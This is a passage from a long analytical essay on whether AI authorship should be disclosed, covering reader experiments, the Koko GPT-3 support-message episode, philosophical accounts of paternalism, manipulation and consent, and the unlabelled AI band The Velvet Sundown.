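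The researchers interrupted the story midway and asked participants what they would give to read the ending. Participants could offer up to fifty cents of their bonus, and also up to six minutes of work copying out text. A random draw then chose money or work and set the amount required. Anyone who had offered at least that amount read the ending and gave only the required amount, even if they had offered more. Participants therefore saved nothing by understating what they would give, and they risked missing the ending.

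The AI label lowered a combined rating of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. People offered about 18 cents under either label, with a difference of 0.2 cents, and the time they offered to work differed by less than three seconds. Reading time was also about the same. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Within this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made no significant difference to offers. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "many seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are."

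Raj and colleagues found a similar result in one of their sixteen experiments. The label did not affect how many people gave up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. In that experiment, though, the plain AI label also had no clear effect on how appealing people found the writing.

This evidence should lower anyone's estimate of how much readers will give up for a human author. A reader who values human authorship highly, like the one in the earlier calculation, should offer less for the AI ending. The test rules out a gap of more than about three cents, roughly a sixth of the average offer, though smaller gaps remain possible.

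The test is narrow, however, because the participants were already halfway through the story. Someone who wants to know what the professor does next may pay to find out regardless of who wrote it. Abel and Johnson accept that the result may not extend to the decision to start an AI story. Also, of those who said that they would pay more for human writing, 63.9% mentioned the livelihoods of human writers. Nothing in the set-up sent the deducted cents to a writer, so this concern gave them no reason to pay more in the experiment.

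The finding is also a poor argument for hiding the label, because the people in the AI group knew what they were reading. If readers in general will pay the same for labelled work, an honest publisher loses nothing by labelling it. If they will pay less, they are acting on information the label gives them, and a defender of hidden labels would have to show that they are making a mistake.

### Whether people are posing

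Danco suspects that preference falsification explains the penalty for AI work. If people mark the work down to please their circle, the penalty should shrink when their circle cannot see them.

Most of the experiments come close to that condition. Raj and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a paid survey website, and Bellaiche and colleagues used Prolific and a similar service. The penalty appeared even though participants' friends weren't watching. Most of the participants in Raj's experiments also saw only one text with one label, so they couldn't rate one label against another. The painting study is more open to doubt, since each person saw both labels and could guess what the researchers were comparing.

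In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the AI label lowered participants' ratings of a story but not what they offered for its ending. Participants gave both in the same private survey, so the absence of an audience cannot explain the difference, and the results do not show that people were posing. More likely, people express an attitude more freely when they give up nothing to do so, or a rating and an offer measure different things. Abel and Johnson suggest that people might pay more for human stories in public, to signal their values.

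Carnevale's second experiment hints that people who take an anti-AI position to win approval may not gain much. Participants judged an advertising employee known for creativity. The employee's reputation fell when they disclosed using AI for creative work, but did not rise when they declared that creativity should come from one's own thoughts.

None of these experiments randomly assigned ratings to be public or private, which would directly test the effect of an audience. Social pressure could still increase the penalty, and people can pretend even to themselves. But the penalty also appears among thousands of strangers filling in forms alone, which is hard to explain if the objection is only a performance.

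### Mistakes about the work and wishes about the maker

Readers can react sincerely to a story and still be mistaken. If one group finds it more predictable than another group does, when the words are the same and only the name above them differs, the label has affected how they read. Haverals and Martin (2025) give the clearest evidence of this in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*. They used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, and found a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards whatever carried the human label. Judges treated the same features as merits under one label and faults under the other. Language models acting as judges showed the bias too, which suggests that it can spread as a habit of criticism, without a personal wish for human company behind it.

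Some objections to AI writing are also really predictions about quality. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that reviewers sometimes use "AI-generated" to mean generic or shallow. These reviewers would presumably have little complaint if the book were good. Others meant it literally, and cited pasted chatbot replies or an author who did not seem to exist.

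But error does not explain the rest of the pattern well. In the painting experiment, the gaps were largest for profundity and worth, which depend much more on where a thing came from, as the value of a grandmother's ring does. If the label worked mainly by distorting what people saw, the gaps should have been largest for liking and beauty. Bellaiche and colleagues also tested how well participants override a tempting wrong answer. If the gaps came from a snap prejudice, they should have been smaller among people who did well on this test. Only the gap in beauty was smaller, and that link was weak and did not reappear in the second study.

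The second painting study controlled for how much effort, feeling and story people saw in each picture. With those controls, people liked the AI-labelled pictures slightly more, except when they thought a picture had taken a great deal of effort. This also suggests that the label affects how much people like a picture largely through what they infer from it. Some of these inferences are true, because a generated picture usually takes less labour than a painted one. People who value labour aren't misjudging the picture if they like it less for that reason.

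Calling the effect "anti-AI bias" already takes a side in this dispute. Bellaiche and colleagues use that term but note, after a reviewer raised the point, that "pro-human bias" would describe the effect equally well. A preference for letters from one's sister could likewise be described as a bias against letters from everyone else.

The penalty probably reflects both mistaken judgments about quality and preferences about who or what made the work. Showing people good AI prose with the label on, or inviting them to take a blind test, can correct the mistakes and leave them to decide whether they mind the authorship. Hiding the label permanently also prevents them from acting on any preference about authorship they would still have after the correction.

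### Why the audition is a poor comparison

A screen suits an audition because the jurors want the best playing, whatever the player's sex. They would be embarrassed to learn that a man's name had made a horn sound richer to them, and the screen keeps that bias out of their judgment. But when a reader wants something a person wrote, hiding whether a person wrote it conceals one of the things she is looking for.

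Jurors also know that the screen is there. They or their orchestra adopted it, and they learn whom they have chosen. The comparison therefore supports blind reading for people who ask for it, as Mark Lawrence's readers did by taking his test. It offers much less support to a publisher that removes the labels without telling readers.

A defender might answer that some jurors sincerely preferred men, and that orchestras were right to ignore them. That is fair, and it shows that sincerity is not always enough reason to respect a preference. But a jury that prefers men denies jobs to qualified women, and it owes candidates a fair hearing. Readers choosing a novel don't owe authors a hearing, and if they pass over a language model's story, it is hard to name anyone they have treated unjustly.

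The unfairness is easier to see when people have used AI only for modest help. Raj and colleagues found about the same penalty for a person who wrote with AI as for AI alone, and in Reimann and Schilke's experiments, participants trusted people less even for using AI to proofread. A writer who checks her grammar with a chatbot could fairly complain that a bare "AI" label misleads readers. A more exact label would answer her complaint and still tell readers how she used AI.

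### Who decides which preferences are mistaken

Economists have a more general way to separate people's errors from their wishes. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences, which people reveal through their behaviour, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. He thought welfare depends on true preferences.

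By this standard, as by Bernheim and Rangel's, a blind choice is weak evidence of a person's true preference, and so is a refusal to read any AI story if it rests on the belief that all of them are bad. Nora's true preference would be the one she held after reading the story, knowing who wrote it and thinking about both. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from malice or envy, which might rule out the preference of the juror who wants only men. A wish to read human authors is not obviously antisocial.

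Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden distrust this whole procedure. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they criticise economists who take people's actual choices, subtract what looks like error, and treat the remainder as what people really want. The method assumes that every person contains a rational agent with settled preferences, and that psychology only interferes with acting on them. They see no good evidence for such an agent. A customer might take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning, he may still feel more like cake when he sees it first. He has made no error that an economist could remove, so there may be no purified preference to recover.

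The friend who discounts Nora's reaction to the label and calls what is left her true taste is purifying her preferences in this sense. To do this, he has to decide that caring about authorship is an error, which is the point in dispute. The same objection applies to critics who say that Nora's real, informed preference is for human fiction. They are also imagining a version of her, and the actual Nora may change her mind from week to week.

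Sugden's alternative is to give people the opportunity to get what they want at the time, whether or not their wants are consistent. Labels fit that aim better than concealment does, because a reader can cover names that she thinks prejudice her but cannot restore names that the publisher has removed.

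## AI-written support messages on Koko

Koko is a free, nonprofit service where people in distress describe a problem anonymously and other users write back. In October 2022, it let those helpers send replies drafted by GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. A support service has a better excuse for concealment than Nora's friend had. A frightened person may be much worse off without a kind reply, and if knowing that a machine drafted it would make it less comforting, well-meaning staff have a reason not to tell her.

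### What Morris reported and what he corrected

According to Edwards's *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, a person using the service on the chat platform Discord answered a bot's multiple-choice questions and wrote a few sentences about their problem, and another user could then reply with a short message. Helpers in the test could ask GPT-3 for a draft, then edit, send or reject it, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*.

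Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the results on 6 January 2023 in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. The test had covered about 30,000 messages. People rated messages that GPT-3 composed under human supervision significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Koko had still withdrawn the feature quickly. Morris wrote that the approach "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped to write the messages.

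Many readers concluded that Koko had fooled people in distress, and that these users rated the messages highly only until they learned that AI had written them. *Discord's Kokobot triggers an ethics controversy* gives this version of events.

Morris began correcting it the next day. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* quotes tweets in which he wrote that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 "without their knowledge" and that the feature was "opt-in". In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), he says that each AI-assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with kokobot", and that users had learned about the bot when they joined. He told Gizmodo that the "people" who learned of the machine's role were himself and his team.

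The helpers certainly knew about the AI, because they decided whether to use its drafts. "Opt-in" describes their choice, not the recipients'. The psychologist John Grohol objected, in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* (2023), that the note was cryptic, that it gave recipients no clear way to refuse, and that outsiders could not check whether "everyone knew". Koko's bot also asked the questions at the start, so a recipient could easily have thought the bot had only passed the reply along. Koko's introduction on Discord promised "real people who truly get you".

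There is therefore strong evidence that Koko disclosed the AI's role poorly, but only weak evidence that it meant to deceive recipients. Staff who wanted recipients to think a human had written the whole reply would be unlikely to have attached a note that mentioned a bot. Some recipients probably thought so anyway. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reports that most of Koko's users are adolescents, and a teenager in a crisis is not well placed to work out what "collaboration" means.

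Morris's correction also removes the finding that made the case famous, that recipients' ratings fell when they found out about the AI. If the note was there from the start, there was no later discovery to cause such a fall. The disappointment came from the team, as Morris said he had begun to recognise the drafts that helpers sent unedited, and that the service "felt kind of sterile".

The high ratings are then harder to explain, because this kind of label usually lowers them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found advice less empathic when it was credited to a human and an AI together, and the drop was about as large as when it was credited to AI alone. Either GPT-3's drafts were good enough to outweigh the note, or many recipients didn't notice it. Morris's thread doesn't give average ratings, which might help to decide between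 these explanations. Helpers also chose when to use a draft, so the assisted and unassisted messages may have answered different kinds of problem.

### Who people want to hear from

Since Koko's uncontrolled test, researchers have run controlled experiments. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a complex situation they were facing and sent each a reply from a person or an AI, with a true or false label saying which. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but labelling a reply as AI-written made them feel less heard. With accurate labels, people felt equally heard by either because the two effects cancelled out, as Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

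*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The benefit shrank if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first study with 272 people and a newer model. The gap between replies labelled as human and those labelled as AI was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. The replies labelled as AI still averaged more than 8 out of 10 for empathy.

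According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label hardly mattered for replies that showed an understanding of what the person felt, but it did matter for replies that expressed shared feeling or concern. This pattern is hard to explain by a general prejudice against machines. An AI can describe someone's grief accurately, but "I'm so sorry, I feel this with you" is true only if the writer shares the feeling.

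Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a wait for a human one. Many chose to wait, some just to have a person read what they had written, without any reply. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the research, reports that some participants were willing to wait up to two years. A two-year wait must have been hypothetical, and the length of the wait made no difference to people's answers, so they were probably expressing an attitude rather than judging whether the wait was worthwhile.

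In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between human and AI replies that were truthfully labelled. In three of the four studies, they imagined events such as a father's sudden death, then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and received a reply from that source. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and later received replies from the sources they had chosen. Across the four studies, participants chose humans between 57% and 62% of the time but rated the AI replies higher. The difference in ratings was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study. It fell to about 0.2 when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other people whose replies had been rated as highly empathic.

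Participants chose away from their friends, with labels showing which options were AI-made, so the studies come close to the missing test for preference falsification. Most participants still slightly preferred humans, but in two of the studies about a quarter chose AI most of the time.

Here the choices favour humans and only the ratings favour AI. Anyone arguing for hiding the labels therefore has to claim that people are choosing what is worse for them, instead of making the usual claim that their choices reveal a taste for AI.

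Wenger's participants rated AI replies only when they had asked for them, so the ratings may not apply to people who did not choose AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, separated choosing AI support from receiving it. Participants said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them which kind it was, and had them exchange messages for five minutes. AI support was better than human support only among people who had chosen AI.

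Talking to the AI nevertheless made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had wanted a person. In a further 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day, and when the conversations were personal, their preferences shifted from humans towards AI. They may have learned that AI was better than they had expected, or formed a habit. Either way, a service that gives people AI replies they didn't ask for can't cite their later choices as proof of what they originally wanted.

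### A kind message or a person's attention

The case for hiding AI on a support service therefore rests on the benefit to users, and there is good evidence that AI-written support helps. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) studied support for people facing verbal harassment. Participants rated their ability to cope at an average of 5.45 after reading replies from language models, compared with 3.83 after replies from human experts and 3.96 after replies from non-experts. They also felt more heard. Speed matters too, for someone who might otherwise spend an hour alone with a dark thought. If labelling a message as AI-written takes away part of the relief, it is fair to ask whether the label helps the person reading it.

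Koko attached a note, so testing this defence requires an invented case. Suppose a similar service leaves the note off because its staff believe people feel better without it. Ines, who has just lost her job, joins because the service promises support from real people. GPT-3 writes her a warm reply, which a helper glances at and sends. She rates it highly and sleeps better that night.

Ines got kind and sensible words, but she may have wanted somebody to spend a few minutes thinking about her, and the helper spent a few seconds. Morris made this point in his thread, comparing an e-card with a card that someone has gone out to buy and post. He said that machines "aren't taking time out of their day to think about you". The participants who would wait just for a person to read their story wanted that attention even without a message.

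However, Wenger's participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, even though they knew which replies were the AI's. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some may have answered as though the AI were a person. People may also judge effort from the text, and a long, careful paragraph looks like hard work whoever or whatever wrote it. If so, the staff can learn from Ines's high rating that the reply looked attentive, but not whether she would have been content with the appearance alone.

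Many people would be glad of a supportive message even if they knew an AI had written it. The staff do not need to deceive them, since they would accept a labelled AI reply, as Wenger's participants did in about four trials out of ten. Others may have no objection to AI but still find a message less comforting when it is labelled. A service could ask them when they join whether they would like the labels left off, so that they would have consented to the concealment. Hiding the label without asking also sends AI replies to people who would have refused if asked, and they have the strongest claim to know.

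Koko's actual arrangement was better than the one Ines met, because a person read each post and decided what to send. But the average response time was well under a minute, which can't have left much time to think. Helpers may also have benefited less. Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) describes the service as based on "helping others to help yourself", and approving a draft probably doesn't do a helper as much good as writing a reply.

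AI can also assist without replacing the helper's attention. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which people received AI suggestions while answering requests for emotional support. Their replies were more empathic than a control group's, especially among people who had found it hard to respond with empathy. The researchers saw no sign that they relied on the tool too much.

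### Whether hiding the machine is paternalistic

The staff who hide GPT-3 from Ines meet all three conditions for paternalism in the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia entry. They withhold the fact she needs to act on her wish for a human reply, she has not agreed to that, and they do it to comfort her. Dworkin's earlier, narrower definition, in his 1972 article *Paternalism*, referred to interference with a person's liberty of action and to the person "being coerced". Nobody coerces Ines, so under that definition the staff may be deceiving her without treating her paternalistically.

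In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Seana Shiffrin argues that a person acts paternalistically when he substitutes his judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is properly hers to decide, because he thinks his own is better. He need not be trying to benefit her. Suppose the staff hide the AI from Ines to shorten the queue for everybody else, and feel free to do so because they think her wish for a human is silly. The staff don't meet Dworkin's third condition, because they aren't acting for her good. Shiffrin would still call this paternalism, because they insult Ines by treating her as unfit to decide who should answer her.

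Shiffrin's account fits Ines's complaint better. If Ines found out, she would probably say that it was up to her whom she confided in, not that the staff had restricted her liberty.

Defenders of concealment might reply that they are only correcting a mistake. In John Stuart Mill's example from *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may seize him and pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. This is the standard case of soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a person doesn't know what he is doing or isn't acting voluntarily. Hard paternalism also permits stopping a man who knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross.

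Ines may well be wrong about AI replies. If she expects them to be cold, she is like Mill's man who thinks an unsafe bridge is sound. But Mill allowed force only because there was no time to warn the man, and the staff have time to write one line. They also don't correct her mistake, because she thinks a person wrote to her and so never learns that an AI reply can be warm. Under soft paternalism, they would offer her a labelled reply and let her see for herself. Only hard paternalism could justify hiding the label from someone who understands what AI replies are like and still wants a human.

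Age matters here because adults routinely overrule teenagers for their own good. A service for adolescents could claim some of that authority, though it is neither their parent nor their doctor. It would also have to show that concealing the use of AI benefits them. In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, Yi, Wedgeworth and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people aged 13 to 28 with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour about supportive messages from their care team. The participants generally disliked the idea of using AI for this, thought it could be impersonal, and wanted to know if anyone used it. Ten interviews can't establish what young people in general want, but the participants were similar to the people Koko serves.

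The charge of paternalism against Koko itself is weak. Morris said the aim was to see whether GPT-3 would make helpers more effective, and by attaching a note, Koko was at least trying to let people judge for themselves. If the note was too obscure for that, the fault was carelessness, not a belief that recipients were unfit to know.

### What makes the influence manipulative

A paternalist can act openly, like the passer-by at the bridge. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about which feature matters.

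In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the standards the manipulator considers proper for them. The staff know that no person wrote the reply, but they want Ines to believe that one did. By Noggle's test they are manipulating her beliefs, even if they mean well. They might not be manipulating her emotions, though, if they think comfort is the right response to those words regardless of their source.

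Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that the essential feature of manipulation is hidden influence, which exploits weak points in how a person makes decisions. Ines's distress is such a weak point, and she can't see that anyone is using it. However, their account concerns decisions, and being comforted is not a decision. The messages therefore manipulate her only if her false belief affects what she does next, such as coming back or confiding something she would tell only a person.

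Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He answers the defence that manipulation can benefit people by arguing that manipulators usually know less than the people they manipulate about what would be good for them. Shi's experiments support this argument. The same AI support was better than a person's for some participants but not for others, and the two groups differed in the choice that concealing the AI takes away.

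Christian Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* proposes a stricter test for AI output that does not depend on anyone's intentions. A statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly when they have the relevant information and time to think. A hidden AI reply that leads Ines to confide in the service again is manipulative if, and only if, she would not have done so knowing the truth.

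The disagreement between Tarsney and Noggle matters most for Koko. Under Tarsney's test, a recipient who overlooked the note and would have wanted a wholly human reply has a complaint, even though nobody meant to mislead her. Noggle's test would clear the staff, because it depends on what they were trying to do. Tarsney's test suits a service that handles 30,000 messages and can't know what each reader is thinking, but it is a harsh way to judge the staff's character and works better as a reason to write a clearer note.

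### When the motive is money

Koko was a nonprofit and withdrew the feature within days, so there is little reason to suspect it of misleading people for profit. Other services have more of a motive. The Harvard Business School AI Institute, drawing lessons for business from Rubin's research, warns that "transparency about AI involvement may pose a threat to engagement outcomes". It advises keeping humans for sensitive conversations, but a less scrupulous firm could take the warning as a reason to stop telling users that AI is involved.

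Suppose Ines instead uses a subscription app, and the firm hides the AI because customers stay longer when they believe a person is writing to them. Her false belief, the messages and the comfort they give her could all be the same as before.

| Account | A note, as on Koko | No note, to comfort her | No note, to keep her paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin's three conditions: paternalism? | No | Yes | No |
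| Shiffrin: paternalism? | No | Yes | Only if the firm also thinks it knows better than she does |
| Noggle: manipulation? | No, without an intent to mislead | Yes | Yes |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: manipulation? | No, if nobody meant to hide the AI | Yes, if it affects a decision | Yes, since the aim is that she stays |
| Sunstein: manipulation? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Tarsney: manipulation? | Yes, if she missed the note and would have chosen otherwise | Yes, if she would have chosen otherwise | Yes, if she would have chosen otherwise |

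Like the publisher that drops labels to save on fees, the firm does not meet Dworkin's condition about motive. None of the accounts of manipulation requires the manipulator to care about the person or to be indifferent to her. Depending on the account, he manipulates her by tricking her, hiding his influence or leading her away from what she would choose, and the firm does all three if she would have left on learning the truth. Its conduct is therefore manipulative but not paternalistic. It is arguably worse than the conduct of the staff, who at least had her welfare in mind.

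Firms seldom admit to a purely commercial motive, and many have mixed motives. An app that hides its AI to keep subscribers can truthfully report that its customers feel better, and present the concealment as a kindness. One way to test whether a firm's motive is paternalistic is to ask whether it would restore the label if research showed that people recovered faster with labelled messages but cancelled sooner.

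## Unlabelled AI songs on streaming services

AI songs on streaming services often reach listeners who did not choose them, through playlists made by software or strangers. In the summer of 2025, one band gained hundreds of thousands of listeners before its makers admitted it was AI-made.

### The Velvet Sundown

The Velvet Sundown released two albums, *Dust and Silence* and *Floating on Echoes*, on Spotify in June 2025. Its profile presented it as a four-piece psychedelic rock group. Louder's *There's a band with more than half a million monthly listeners* lists four supposed members: Gabe Farrow on vocals and mellotron, Lennie West on guitar, Milo Rains on keyboards and Orion "Rio" Del Mar on drums. None of them appeared to exist outside the band. The profile also carried praise that seemed to come from the music magazine Billboard. RouteNote's *The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band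 or clever streaming experiment?* quotes part of this praise, which calls the music "the memory of something you never lived".

The songs appeared in Discover Weekly, a playlist that Spotify's software assembles for each user. They also appeared on third-party playlists, some with hundreds of thousands of followers, according to Michigan Public (2025). Reddit users became suspicious because they could find so little about the group. In late June, someone using the name Andrew Frelon posed as its spokesman and talked to reporters about its use of AI, then admitted to inventing the connection.

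According to Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*, the real project came forward on 3 July and described itself as a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", with AI supporting the composition, voices and images. American Songwriter's *Viral Indie Rock Band With Over 1 Million Monthly Spotify Listeners* quotes more of the new profile, which included the line "This isn't a trick – it's a mirror" and described the band as an artistic provocation.

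While the band's origin was still in doubt, RouteNote reported over 400,000 monthly listeners and Louder more than half a million. The figure had passed a million by the time ABS-CBN's *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band admits* covered the admission. News outlets had been speculating about the band for days by then, so the million probably includes people who listened because they had heard it might be AI, as well as people who had no idea.

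### How much AI music people hear

The best figures on AI music come from Deezer, a French streaming service that runs its own detector for fully AI-generated tracks. It received about 10,000 of these tracks a day in January 2025 and over 30,000 a day later that year, or 28% of all new tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. Wendel (2026), writing for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the number had reached nearly 90,000 a day by October 2026 and that these tracks made up more than half of all deliveries on peak days.

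Few people listen to AI-generated songs. Fully AI-generated tracks account for between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, someone uploads tracks and has software play them to collect royalties, so the streams don't reflect listeners' tastes. The fraudulent share across Deezer's whole catalogue was 8%, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If 85% of all AI streams were fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of streams on Deezer.

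Critics of AI music can misuse these figures too, because low figures on a service that does not recommend the songs are weak evidence that people dislike them. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so most of its users seldom come across one. Viljoen's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute nevertheless argues that dislike of AI music "also shows up in revealed preference", citing Deezer's director of research, who said that genuine listening was not gaining much traction and was concentrated on a few viral tracks.

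### What listeners assume and what they want

Deezer has twice commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries. In the 2025 survey, people heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% could not tell which were which. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, about one in eight people would have passed by guessing "human" or "AI" at random for each song. A pass rate of 3% would then suggest that people were not guessing evenly, and that many took the AI songs for human ones.

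*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported the second survey in November, which also asked people about their own playlists. Among those who use streaming services, 74% did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in them. Deezer compared this with the playlists of over 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October, and found that nearly 57% of these people had at least one such track. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of people would be wrong about their own playlists.

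That comparison needs some caution, because the groups were different people and a single AI track among thousands was enough to count. The result is also very sensitive to the detector's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one human song in 1,000, it would find an "AI track" in about 63% of 1,000-song libraries that contained none. At one mistake in 10,000 songs, the figure would be about 10%. Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. The 74% does not depend on the detector, however, and it shows that most listeners assume people made their music.

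80% of respondents said that services should label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommends a fully AI-generated track. Only 41% wanted to filter such tracks out, down from 45% a year earlier, and 61% said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. Many listeners therefore want to know whether a track is AI-generated, but may still be willing to listen to it if it is.

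### The rules on three services

Deezer has labelled albums containing AI-generated music since June 2025. In July 2026 it announced that it would also delete fully AI-generated tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months (PCWPlus, *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*). It has promised that before the end of 2026 users will be able to switch off AI-generated tracks and artists in their search results. Dent's *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms* (June 2026) describes a Deezer tool that lets people who use other services check their playlists for AI music.

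Spotify relies more on what artists and record companies declare. In September 2025 it announced support for an industry standard for song credits that lets them state whether AI produced the vocals, instruments or other parts. It also banned unauthorised imitations of artists' voices and introduced a filter for mass uploads, but it did not ban AI music. These declarations inform listeners only if the makers are honest, which the makers of The Velvet Sundown were not when they invented a drummer for the band.

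Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, announced in January 2026 that it would not allow music made wholly or in substantial part by AI, and asked users to report suspected cases.

Under these rules, a buyer on Bandcamp has good reason to assume that an unlabelled album is human work, so someone who sells AI music there without disclosing it exploits the site's assurance. Listeners on a service that permits AI music and leaves disclosure to the makers have no such assurance, though they may think they do.

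### What a stream reveals

In the blind tests, people at least compared two things and picked one. A playlist plays one song at a time, and Spotify counts a stream after thirty seconds. Someone who is cooking when an unfamiliar song comes on will probably let it play unless it annoys her enough to stop and skip it. Her stream is evidence only that she found the song tolerable at that moment.

Monthly listeners are an even weaker measure, because one play in a month is enough to count someone. The Velvet Sundown's million listeners could in principle have been a million people who each played one song and never returned. Louder also raised the possibility that software accounted for some of them, though no evidence has settled this. Louder's *The 'popularity' of an AI-generated rock band was inevitable* called the numbers "shallow and meaningless". That goes slightly too far, since a song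 that people found unbearable would not have lasted on popular playlists. The figures support the modest conclusion that the music was good enough to pass for the psychedelic rock on those playlists.

Saving, replaying or buying a song is stronger evidence that a listener likes it, because each takes a decision. According to DW, "Walk My Walk", by the entirely AI-made act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart in November 2025. Buyers must have liked the song, but they can have accepted its AI origin only if they knew about it. DW calls the truth "muddier" than the impression that listeners are welcoming AI music "with open arms and ears".

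The most useful figure, which Spotify could calculate, would be how many people who saved a Velvet Sundown song before 3 July kept playing it once they knew it was AI-made.

### An invented band and a silent playlist

The makers of The Velvet Sundown gave four musicians names and instruments and presented a tribute attributed to a magazine, so readers of the profile would be misled by its claims, not only by its omissions. Calling the project a mirror afterwards does not change this. A provocation about authorship works only if people first believe the band is real, so the makers intended that belief or at least needed it. Listeners had not agreed to take part, unlike the people who took Alexander's art test.

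Most unlabelled AI songs come with no such story. They have only a title and an artist's name, which is all that many human musicians publish. If 74% of users assume that people made their music, a maker who stays silent to preserve that assumption is deceiving them, but one who just has nothing to say about the song is not, even if listeners end up with the same false belief.

Spotify hosted the false profile and its software recommended the songs, but that is different from telling the lie itself, and there is no evidence that its staff knew the truth in June 2025. Louder mentions unproved allegations that Spotify pads playlists with "ghost artists" to reduce what it pays to real ones. If that were true of this band, Spotify's silence would have been deliberate and self-serving.

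### When a false belief defeats consent

A defender of unlabelled playlists can accept all of this and still say that the listeners consented, because they pressed play and could have skipped. This reply depends on the idea that people can be deceived and still consent. For example, a profile that lied only about the drummer's home town would deceive listeners without affecting their consent to hear the music. Philosophers have worked out how deception relates to consent mainly for sex, where much more is at stake, but they rely on general principles about rights.

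Dougherty's *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013) gives the strictest account of when deception defeats consent. He imagines that Aisha asks to bring her dog, a Chihuahua, into his flat. She knows that he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him that it is a Great Dane, and he gives her the key. He did not agree to admit that dog, so Aisha has in effect trespassed. Dougherty holds that deception about any deal-breaker defeats consent, however trivial the fact may seem to others, because the person whose consent is needed decides whether it matters.

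Dougherty explains this by arguing that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and that their intentions can have unspoken limits. Someone who lets a friend bring a dog has not agreed to a rabid one, even if she never thought about rabies. He accepts that this explanation also applies where no one is deceived. In one of his cases, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that Stalin once owned them, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty concludes that Courtney did not validly consent, but that Candace is fully excused because her ignorance was justified.

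In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) agree that a lie about a deal-breaker defeats consent but reject his explanation. They argue that if any unknown deal-breaker is enough to defeat consent, two people on a successful first date would have to question each other for at least an hour before going to bed, since something about one of them would probably put the other off. They also object that his account cannot separate an agreement that was never valid from one that a person later regrets because it felt different from what she expected.

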